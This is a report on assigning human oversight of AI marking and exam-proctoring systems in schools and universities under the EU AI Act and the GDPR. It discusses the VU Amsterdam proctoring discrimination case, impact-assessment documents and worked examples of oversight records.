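A university might require its lecturers to use an AI marking system for first-year essays. If lecturers must look at the system's mark but may give a different one, the requirement limits their choice of method, but they still judge the essay themselves. The AI Act gives them no right to refuse, though academic freedom may give them an argument against the requirement, stronger in some countries than in others. The university could reduce the conflict by letting lecturers record their own mark before they see the system's.

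A university that uses AI to mark essays could let lecturers who object mark by hand. If it chose their essays at random, it would have a set of marks to compare with the AI system's.

If lecturers must accept the system's mark unless the head of department agrees to alter it, they lack the authority that Article 26(2) requires of an overseer. The head of department then has to be the overseer and needs time to read the essays. If the head approves the marks without reading them, the university also risks breaching the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

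An order to override the system can also cause errors. The university might find that the system marks 30 second-language writers an average of 4 points too low out of 100, and tell lecturers to add 4 points to each of these students' marks. But suppose the system took 12 points too many from 10 of them and marked the other 20 correctly. The change would leave 10 students 8 points short and give 20 students 4 points they did not earn, so all 30 marks would be wrong.

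Lecturers could reasonably refuse to sign those marks. The university should instead stop using the system for this group and pay lecturers to re-mark the 30 essays. University leaders can require a review without dictating its result. If two lecturers disagree about an essay, a third examiner is a better judge than the software whose marks are in doubt.

### Utrecht University's rules for high-risk AI

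At Utrecht University in the Netherlands, staff who suspect that a tool used in teaching is high-risk report it to the university's AI governance officer for education. A certified AI compliance officer (CAICO) must then assess the risk, including for chatbots and AI tutors, so lecturers do not have to interpret the Act themselves.

Utrecht University tells staff that a few adjustments may move a tool into a lower risk category. For example, a marking tool could be limited to practice essays. Somebody then has to check periodically that no lecturer is using it for final grades.

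The university also sets out which duties it has in four situations.

| What the university does | Its duties |
|---|---|
| Buys a finished tool and uses it | Deployer |
| Develops a tool and supplies it to others | Provider |
| Develops a tool and uses it for its own teaching | Provider and deployer |
| Adapts an existing tool so that its purpose or risk changes | Provider and deployer |

The third row matters for universities because their researchers often build the tools. The Act largely excludes pure AI research, but Utrecht advises researchers to report early if they hope to use a potentially high-risk result in teaching.

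Utrecht lists 11 duties for deployers of high-risk systems, from keeping logs to assessing the effect on fundamental rights. The university has chosen a method from its own Data School for that assessment. Its page still gives the start date that applied before the July amendments.

The rules are much clearer about how to classify AI systems than about who oversees them. They call for "trained personnel" but do not specify whether that means the lecturer, the examination committee or a central office, or who may suspend a system. A central officer can classify a marking system, but each faculty will have to decide who checks the marks. Utrecht expects to have few high-risk systems in education, so it could decide these questions one system at a time.

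### Early adopters in England

England's schools are outside the AI Act and can set their own rules for AI within the law on data protection, child safety and intellectual property. In spring 2025 the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, interviewed leaders at 21 schools, further education colleges and multi-academy trusts (organisations that run several schools) that had adopted AI early. Ofsted's *‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’* (2025) describes how these organisations organised responsibility for AI.

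Most had an "AI champion", typically a teacher interested in technology, who persuaded senior leaders, trained colleagues and matched tools to teachers' needs. Larger colleges and trusts also brought together the people in charge of data, IT and the curriculum, because AI affected all three. Single schools found this harder, and their leaders often set up staff working groups instead.

Two of the organisations had a committee of network managers and leaders of teaching and learning to approve AI tools. At one college, the teaching, IT and data protection teams met monthly to decide on staff requests for new tools. One trust blocked staff access to AI while a working group tested several products, then chose one for all its schools.

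These arrangements control which tools enter a school. Ofsted found much less about what happened once tools were in use. Some leaders had not yet considered how to evaluate AI's effects, and few had decided what success would look like beyond the pilot. The trust that had blocked access tracked the use of individual tools and surveyed staff and students twice a year. This shows which tools are popular, but it would not reveal that a tool marks some pupils too harshly.

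Champions are useful trainers because they know the tools best. But their role is to win colleagues over, which makes them awkward overseers, so a school should not rely on them alone to recommend dropping a tool. The working group could name another member to collect reports of faults and take them to the head teacher.

Most of the tools helped staff to plan lessons, adapt materials and write letters, and few of these uses would be high-risk under the Act. Ofsted's statement that the Act classes all AI in education as high-risk is wrong. A deputy head at an independent school told staff to "be responsible for whatever you create". This works for a worksheet, which the teacher can read before the lesson, but it would work less well for an exam-marking system, because no single teacher can see its patterns of error.

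### Roles for teachers, leaders and developers

Bellas and colleagues assign roles to everyone involved with an AI system in a school, including students and policymakers. The table summarises three of these roles.

| Who | What they do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Check the system's recommendations, adapt them to the class, look for bias | Why this student received this result |
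| School leaders | Oversee the introduction of AI, follow policy, train staff, monitor overall performance | How the system behaves in general, and where it is weak |
| Developers | Build in manual overrides, audit for fairness, use feedback from schools | What teachers see when the system goes wrong |

Bellas and colleagues also argue that the right overseer depends on the purpose of the oversight. Checking whether essay grades are accurate requires a teacher who knows the subject, while checking whether admissions decisions are fair requires someone who understands the fairness measures the system uses. A school that appoints one person to do both may need to train that person separately for each task.

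Their advice on training is less convincing. They want schools to teach how AI works in general and avoid training on specific products, so that schools do not become dependent on one supplier. But overseers also need training on the system they check, and schools can limit dependence on a supplier through the contract.

They did not test any of these roles in a school. The scenarios they use to explain the roles are invented but help show where a single grade and a faulty system need different responses.

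### A marking system, from output to appeal

In one of their scenarios, a university's essay-marking software gives lower scores to students from diverse linguistic backgrounds. They recommend that the university stop using the software and review it with staff, students and parents. An appeal against one grade would leave the software running, so the division of work has to cover both appeals and the suspension and review of the software.

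In a secondary school that marks final history essays with software, it could look like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who sees the system's mark? | The pupil's teacher, after reading the essay; pupils see only the mark that a teacher has confirmed |
| Who may overturn it? | The teacher, for any essay; the examinations officer may withdraw the marks of a whole year group |
| Who hears the appeal? | A second teacher re-marks the essay without seeing the earlier marks; a body outside the school hears any further appeal |
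| Who looks for patterns? | The examinations officer, who receives every changed mark and every appeal |

Pupils should not see the system's mark before a teacher confirms it. A pupil who has seen a 70 will feel punished by a 62, and teachers who expect complaints may leave marks that are too high and correct mainly those that are too low, which would distort the results.

The second teacher should not know the earlier marks, because they could influence the new one. The school must still tell the pupil, on request, what role the system played. The body that hears a further appeal needs both the system's original mark and the teacher's. If the school keeps only the final grade, nobody can later tell whether the teacher judged the essay or copied the system's mark.

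Many universities already have appeal bodies. In 2023 a politics student at VU Amsterdam appealed to its Examination Appeals Board against the grades two examiners had given a resit thesis. The case did not concern AI, but a student could presumably appeal in the same way if an examiner adopted a grade produced by AI software. The board would have to ask how the examiner reached the grade, which boards used to human marking may not think to do.

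### An exam-monitoring system, from output to appeal

Leadership needs to approve proctoring software, which monitors online exams, before anyone uses it. In May 2020 the executive board of the University of Amsterdam formally decided to use Proctorio during the pandemic, only for exams with no suitable alternative. Eskens (2021) reproduces the decision in a commentary on a court case about it. The Dutch data protection authority also wants institutions to adopt institution-wide rules on such software, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

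The software can harm students during the exam by wrongly refusing to let them in, for example because it does not detect a face, or by wrongly flagging their behaviour as suspicious. A refusal needs somebody who can act within minutes, while a flag can wait until after the exam.

| Question | When the software refuses a student | When the software flags a student |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees it? | An invigilator on duty | A trained reviewer, who watches the recording |
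| Who may overturn it? | The invigilator, who can admit the student and grant extra time | The reviewer may dismiss the flag; only the examination committee may find that the student cheated |
| Who hears the student? | The committee, which can offer a new exam; a complaints officer | The appeals board |

The reviewer is necessary because most flags can be wrong even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose 6 of 300 candidates cheat, and the software flags 5 of them and 5% of the 294 honest candidates, or about 15 people. Three quarters of the 20 flagged candidates are then innocent. Bellas and colleagues wrongly take a recall of 99% in tools that detect AI-written essays to mean that the tool may falsely accuse 1 in 100 students. Recall is the share of real cases that a tool catches. The number of false accusations depends on the false positive rate, which a school has to ask for separately.

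In a Dutch case, the examination committee at Open Universiteit (2023) declared an exam invalid, and the student went to the appeals board. A student whom the software repeatedly logs out has no decision to appeal and can only complain. The outcome then depends on whether the institution investigates.

Overseers cannot correct some faults. Colonna explains that the AI Act bans systems in education that infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical and safety purposes. An exam program that scored candidates' nervousness from their faces would probably be illegal no matter how carefully someone reviewed the scores.

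### The complaint at VU Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, took online exams in the academic year 2020/21. The proctoring software Proctorio often failed to detect her face, showed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and several times logged her out during an exam. She suspected that the software worked less well because she is Black, and she complained to the university.

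The university denied discrimination. It asked the supplier, which said an outside investigation had found no fault. The university also argued from its own log data that Pocornie had not had an unusually high number of problems. She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination.

In an interim ruling in December 2022, the institute found that the student had presented enough evidence for a presumption of discrimination, because research showed that face detection generally worked less well on people with darker skin and both sides agreed that she had had trouble. According to the institute's press release, in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), the supplier's research was not public, and the university had not sufficiently compared her situation with that of other students.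 The institute gave the university ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

In its final ruling, on 17 October 2023, the institute found that the university had not discriminated against her by using the software, because the university had shown that her login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. But it found that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint. Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper, reported in *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* that the university had waited seven months before dealing with the complaint, and that the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination.

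VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) states that the university had not handled the complaint "with sufficient care", but does not mention that the institute found discrimination in that handling. The university apologised and promised to review its complaint procedures. Such rulings are not binding, as NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* notes. However, researchers found that well over three quarters of the institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures, according to a government letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate.

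The ruling does not clear the software in general. In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticises the institute for examining only Pocornie's case. The group had analysed the university's statistical evidence at the request of her advisers, and argued that it did not prove the software free of discrimination. The group sided with Pocornie, but one student's bad connection is clearly weak evidence of how the program treats others.

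Log data can mislead here. In an invented example, 20 of 300 students have dark skin, and the face check fails for 15% of them and 5% of the other 280. That is 3 failures among the dark-skinned students and 14 among the rest. The university could truthfully reply that most students with problems were not dark-skinned, although dark-skinned students were three times as likely to have them.

Even comparing the two rates would be inconclusive, because a face check that fails 5% of the time would fail for 3 or more students in a group of 20 about one time in thirteen by chance. The university would need figures from several exams, or a test in which volunteers with different skin tones try the face check in the same room.

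The institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, since the university had relied on the supplier's information under the pressure of the pandemic. A university that buys such software without that pressure could hardly count on the same leniency. Once the high-risk rules apply, a complaint like Pocornie's, combined with published research on the same fault, may also require the university to suspend use and report the risk before anyone has proved discrimination.

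Outside supervision did not uncover the delay either. In September 2022 the minister told the Tweede Kamer that institutions must respond adequately to complaints, and that VU Amsterdam reported having investigated this one with great care. The institute reached a different conclusion a year later. An institution could guard against this by recording the date of every complaint about an AI system and having someone outside the department that bought the system report to the board any complaints still open after, say, four weeks.

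### Training, named responsibility and the thinner evidence

Half of the teachers in England who answered a Department for Education survey used generative AI, according to figures Ofsted cited in June 2025. Among those who did not, 64% said they did not know enough about AI to use it in their role, and 35% were concerned about the risks. In a 2024 survey for Bett, an education technology trade show, 69% of UK teachers said their school had not implemented AI.

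The surveys differ in their respondents and questions, but together they suggest that many teachers use AI in schools that have made no arrangements for it. They measure use and confidence, so they cannot show how many teachers have been trained on a particular system or how many schools have named someone responsible for one.

Ofsted's study is much smaller than the federal survey with figures on who is accountable for evaluating predictive AI in American hospitals. It covers 21 organisations, all enthusiastic about AI, and its researchers spoke only to leaders, so it does not show whether teachers knew whom to tell about a fault. Ofsted's inspections will not provide this information either, because inspectors consider the effects of AI where they come across it but do not evaluate AI tools directly.

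Evidence on the overseers is also weaker in education than in medicine. Researchers have measured how often radiologists and other clinicians accept wrong advice from AI, but Ofsted, Colonna, and Bellas and colleagues did not measure how often teachers catch wrong marks. The software has often had less scrutiny too. Unlike most makers of diagnostic software, the providers of most high-risk education systems will assess their own products under the AI Act. Colonna calls research on how AI law and education law conflict "practically non-existent".

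A ministry could cheaply collect some of the missing figures by asking every school that uses AI for grades, admissions or exam monitoring who is responsible for the system, who may switch it off, and how many paid hours teachers have for checking it.

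## How the division is recorded in compliance documents

The AI Act and data protection law require many documents on high-risk systems, but no single document has to state who is responsible, who may switch the system off and how much time overseers have. The table lists the documents in roughly the order an organisation encounters them.

| Document | Who writes or keeps it | What it can reveal about oversight |
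|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Which oversight measures the provider thinks the system needs |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Which measures the deployer should carry out |
| Data protection impact assessment | Deployer | Human review, if the deployer lists it as a safeguard |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | How the deployer carries out the measures and handles complaints |
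| Registration entry | Provider; also deployers that are public authorities | Summaries of the two assessments |
| Logs | Deployer or provider, whoever controls them | What overseers did, as far as the system records it |
| Training records | Deployer, by choice | Who has learned to oversee this system |

### Documents from the provider

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider writes technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. It must keep this file for ten years after the system goes on the market. The Act sets no such period for a school's own oversight records. If a former pupil challenges a grade after five years, the provider's file will still exist, but the school may have no record of who reviewed the essay.

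The school receives the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* also requires providers to submit them to the EU database of high-risk systems, except for uses in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Once providers have registered their products, a school can compare the checks that providers of rival marking systems specify before it contacts a supplier. A parent could read in the database that the provider wants a second teacher to re-mark borderline essays, and ask the school whether this happens.

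Entries for systems that providers consider exempt under Article 6(3) will be less informative, because the July amendments deleted the field for a summary of the provider's reasons. The provider must still state which condition for exemption it relies on. It must also keep a record of its reasoning that national authorities can request, as the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union explain. A school that doubts whether a marking tool is exempt has to ask the provider for its reasons.

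### The data protection impact assessment

Under the GDPR, an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. A hospital that runs software on thousands of patients' scans will normally need one, and so will most schools that grade pupils with AI. The organisation's data protection officer advises on the DPIA. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* lists the minimum content: a description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks, and the measures that address them.

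Human review is usually among the measures listed in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they write a DPIA, so the error rates and known limits in the instructions should appear in it. But the GDPR does not require the organisation to identify the reviewers or to show that they catch mistakes.

An organisation has a reason to describe human review generously, because it must consult the data protection authority before processing the data if a high risk remains after all the measures. A school that writes "a teacher checks every mark" can record a lower remaining risk even if nobody has worked out how long a check takes.

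The DPIA may be the only impact assessment the hospital has to make for the head-scan software, so it is a sensible place to describe the overseers. It is still an awkward fit, because a missed bleed is a patient safety issue and a data protection officer may know little about radiology.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has published a draft DPIA template with an explanatory document. Organisations may use the template or keep their own method.

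### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 applies to the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. It binds public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance must also make the assessment. The table applies these rules to invented cases.

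| Deployer and use | Assessment required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public school marks final essays | Yes | Public body, listed use |
| Private school with recognised diplomas marks final essays | Almost certainly | Education is a public service |
| Public hospital reads head scans | Generally no | High-risk as a medical device, not as a listed use |
| Public hospital ranks patients in the emergency department | Yes | Emergency triage is a listed use |
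| Public hospital ranks applicants for nursing jobs | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| Private software company ranks job applicants | No | Listed use, but no public service |

A public hospital therefore has to assess the software that ranks its job applicants but not the software that reads its head scans, although a missed bleed can kill. This difference may be justified because an outside body has already examined the scan software as a medical device. But that body did not examine the hospital's night rota, so perhaps nobody outside the hospital looks at whether the radiologists have time to check the software.

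Emergency triage is less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because some triage tools are medical devices. Under the amended Article 43, a system can be both a regulated product and a listed use. A hospital whose triage tool is a medical device should not assume it is exempt from the assessment. It can ask the market surveillance authority, or do the assessment anyway.

Private organisations are covered if they provide a public service. Recital 96 of the EU AI Act gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples. A private secondary school that awards recognised diplomas is almost certainly covered, but a company that sells evening language courses could argue that it is not.

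The duty concerns the first use of a system. A public school that began using its marking system in 2026 probably couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that first use is over, because public authorities' existing systems must comply with the whole Act by 2 August 2030.

### What the assessment has to contain about overseers

In the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces, two of the six points in Article 27(1) deal with oversight. Under point (e), the school describes "the implementation of human oversight measures, according to the instructions for use". Under point (f), it describes what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. Point (e) mainly concerns the teachers who check marks, while point (f) concerns the people who receive complaints, investigate faults and stop the system. Neither point expressly requires a name, a caseload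 or a statement of who may suspend use.

In similar cases, a school may rely on an earlier assessment or on the provider's. Twelve schools under one board could share most of the text on the general risks of automated marking. Points (e) and (f) would be harder to share, because the provider and the other schools do not know how many hours each school pays its teachers for checking.

The school must update the assessment when it considers that something described there has changed. Whether this duty has any effect depends on how specific the text is. If the assessment gives teachers 15 minutes per essay and the school later cuts this to five, it has to correct the text. If the assessment states only that teachers review the marks, the school can make the same cut without updating it.

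After the assessment, the school notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits the completed template, but does not have to wait for approval. The penalty for skipping the assessment is less certain than for other breaches, because the Act's list of infringements with fines of up to €15 million includes Article 26 but not Article 27. The July amendments added two supplier duties to that list but did not add Article 27. Member states can still set their own penalties.

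Many organisations will find the assessment difficult, because the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. In its press release, FRA also called for enough money, staff and technical support for the authorities that supervise AI. Without these resources, an authority could file the assessments without reading them.

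### The AI Office's questionnaire

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to implement the Act, published a draft of the required template on 16 November 2026, with contributions from FRA. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so they should cover oversight measures under point (e) and governance and complaints under point (f). A draft explanatory notice sets out who must make the assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

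Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. The July amendments let them cite or copy in the relevant parts of a DPIA that already meets one of the obligations. This saves work, but a vague sentence about human review in the DPIA can then end up as the answer in both documents.

The Commission invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. The consultation is still open, and schools and hospitals could use it to ask for separate fields recording each overseer's caseload and who may suspend the system. An organisation that has already made these decisions could fill in the fields in a minute, while others would notice that they had not made them.

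Unofficial guides and templates are already available. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out the main elements of a model template. His May 2026 advisory note for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, has a section on allocating tasks but is not official guidance. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire for public authorities. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from the Catalan network DPD en xarxa combines both assessments and has a section on the actors involved, where a school could name its overseers, but at 64 pages it is long for a village school with one marking system.

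### Registration entries, logs and training records

Before they use most systems on the Annex III list, public authorities must register themselves, select the system in the EU database and register its use, under Article 49(3) as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX. Their entry contains the deployer's contact details, those of the person who submits the information, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of the fundamental rights assessment and the DPIA.

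None of these fields records the overseer. The person who submits the entry may be an administrator who has not seen any of the essays. A reader will learn who checks the marks only if the school mentions it in a summary. Private schools do not normally have to register, so their pupils' parents usually have no summary to look up.

Logs come closer to showing what overseers do. If the system records it, a log can show whether a teacher opened the essays before approving the marks. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, so a marking system might record that somebody confirmed a mark at 10:14 but not who did. A school should check this before it buys, because it cannot add the names afterwards.

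The minimum retention period of six months is too short for some checks. A school that sets final exams every June cannot compare this year's marks with last year's if it deletes the logs at Christmas. The Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, while data protection law limits how long the school may keep records about identifiable pupils. One solution is to keep full logs until the appeal period ends, and after that only summary figures, such as the average gap between the system's marks and the teachers'. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the provider may control the logs, so the school needs a contractual right to a copy.

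The Act requires overseers to have the necessary training but does not expressly require anyone to record it. A certificate from a general course on AI is weak evidence, because it does not show that a teacher knows how the school's system fails. The school could more usefully record which version of the system the teacher practised on, which wrong marks the exercise contained and how many the teacher found. When the provider updates the system, the school can then see whose practice is out of date.

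### Accountability frameworks and standards

The AI Act expressly requires only providers to record how they divide responsibility internally. Under Article 17, a provider's quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. A school that grades pupils with an AI system, or a hospital that uses one, has no such express duty, so any responsibility matrix it draws up is voluntary.

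The Commission has published the reference to EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard, in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption does not help a school show that it has assigned competent overseers under Article 26.

There is still no European standard on human oversight, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a "trustworthiness framework" that is meant to cover it. In May 2026 only three draft standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, had gone out for public comment, according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) on the legal blog Data Protection Report. Most of the others were still in preparation. The risk management draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and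 explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). This could lead makers of school software to examine risks to children more closely.

Even a finished oversight standard would probably concern mainly how providers meet Article 14. Standards may eventually cover hospitals' duties too, because the July amendments require the Commission to request standards that combine the Act with product law, such as the rules on medical devices, and the amendments refer to a part of the Act that includes Article 26. An international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was at the committee draft stage in 2025.

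Schools and hospitals can already use the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, which suits organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority. Its list of controls includes defined roles, a way for staff to report concerns, and event logs. An organisation could base its matrix on these parts without paying for a certificate. Certification auditors examine how the organisation manages AI, and do not normally test whether its radiologists catch bleeds the AI missed. The certificate also gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

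### Public algorithm registers

Some governments publish records with more detail about the people involved than the EU database will have. The Dutch government's algorithm register has a field for human intervention, where public bodies describe how staff can check and adjust the results. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for public bodies, has fields for the senior responsible owner, human decisions and review, required training, and appeals. The British format is closer to a responsibility matrix because it links each tool to a senior official.

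In both countries the public body describes its own arrangements. It could complete the Dutch field with an entry such as "an employee always takes the final decision". That may be true, but a benefit applicant could not learn from it whether the employee spends two minutes or twenty on a case.

Readers learn more from figures that they can combine. In an invented entry, a benefits office scores 50,000 applications a year and has ten caseworkers who review every score. Each caseworker reviews 5,000 a year on average, or about 23 on each of 220 working days. In a seven-hour day, that leaves about 18 minutes per application if they do nothing else. Whether this is enough depends on the files, but an applicant's lawyer or a local journalist could ask the office about it.

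### One school's record, written twice

Gaube and colleagues designed their template for developers, deployers, auditors and regulators. Its fields follow their framework, covering the task layer, each level of oversight and the steps of the oversight loop.

Suppose a secondary school uses AI instead of a second teacher as the second marker for 120 final history essays. Four teachers mark 30 essays each. The table shows a vague and a useful version of part of the record. The template has no field for a review date, so the school has added one.

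| Field | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risks | Fair and efficient marking | Second mark for 120 final history essays; the system may undermark second-language writers |
| Personnel | A teacher reviews all grades | The pupil's history teacher, with a named deputy |
| Caseload | Teachers have sufficient time | 30 essays per teacher, with 7.5 paid hours to mark them |
| Monitoring | Teachers watch for errors | Teachers record their own mark before they see the system's; the examinations officer compares the two sets after each exam |
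| Power to overturn | Teachers can intervene | The teacher's mark stands; if the two differ by more than 10 points, the head of history reads the essay without seeing either mark, and decides |
| Escalation | Management deals with problems | If the system's marks for any group average more than 3 points below the teachers', the examinations officer suspends it that day; the head teacher informs the provider and the authority |
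| Review date | Regularly | 1 September each year, and after every update |

An inspector would struggle to prove the vague version wrong, since a teacher who glances at a list of grades has arguably reviewed them all. The useful version can be checked against the payroll, which shows whether the school paid for the 7.5 hours, and the logs, which may show whether teachers entered their own marks before opening the system's.

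Writing down numbers also reveals work that nobody has planned. If the gaps between the teacher's marks and the system's are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points, about 10% will exceed 10 points. The head of history will then have to read 11 or 12 essays, which takes about three hours. Lowering the limit to 5 points would raise this to about 49 essays and 12 hours. The record should therefore include a caseload for the head of history too.

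The limit for suspending the system needs a similar calculation. If 24 of the pupils write in a second language, their average gap has a standard deviation of 6/√24, or about 1.2 points. A fair system would exceed the 3-point limit by chance less than once in a hundred exams, while a system that took 4 points off these pupils would exceed it about four times in five. A 1-point limit would suspend a fair system in about one exam in five, and the staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

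Gaube and colleagues also include a field for how oversight tools can fail. The school's comparison of marks fails if teachers look at the system's mark first and adjust their own to match, because the two sets will then agree even when the system is wrong. The school could ask the provider to hide the system's mark until the teacher has entered one.

Gaube and colleagues applied the template to their four cases and found that specific answers required knowledge of the task, the technology and the rules. A school could bring together a history teacher, the examinations officer and the municipality's data protection officer for an afternoon. The record only needs job titles. Names can go on a separate staff list, so that the record stays correct when someone resigns. The school can then copy the rows on personnel, caseload, monitoring and power to overturn into point (e) of its fundamental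 rights assessment, and the row on escalation into point (f), where it also has to describe how pupils can complain.

### Why checklists and tests both fall short as proof

Even the useful version of the record shows only what the school has arranged. An authority could check whether the arrangement works with a checklist or an empirical test, two methods that Langer and colleagues compare in their paper on human oversight requirements.

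The history department would pass a checklist covering training and a stop button, and so might a department whose teachers approve everything. Adding items would not solve the problem, because there could be any number of them. Langer and colleagues mention items on specific skills and on the maximum length of an oversight shift. It is also unclear how often auditors should repeat the check, or whether they should repeat it when there is evidence of a failure.

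Empirical tests give much better evidence. Researchers can also use them to find out which of several designs, such as different explanations of the system's marks, helps overseers most. But a single study may not be reliable enough, so Langer and colleagues suggest that requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses of many studies. Results also go out of date when the arrangement changes, for example if two of the four history teachers leave or the provider updates the system.

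Both methods need a right answer to measure against, and questions of fairness often don't have one. Definitions of fairness conflict, and two good history teachers can mark the same essay several points apart. A test with planted errors can show whether teachers catch a very low mark on an excellent essay. But a bias of 4 points against second-language writers is smaller than the ordinary disagreement over a single essay, so a teacher could pass the test and never notice the bias. The examinations officer's comparison would probably reveal it, so a test of the whole arrangement would have to include the officer.

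Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly when auditors arrive afterwards and the organisation argues that its approach was the best possible. A dated record makes this harder. If the school wrote down a 3-point limit in September and the system's marks for second-language writers averaged 5 points below the teachers' in June, the school cannot plausibly claim in July that the gap was acceptable. The record would still not prove that the teachers' marks were right, and the school would need independent markers to check a sample of essays.
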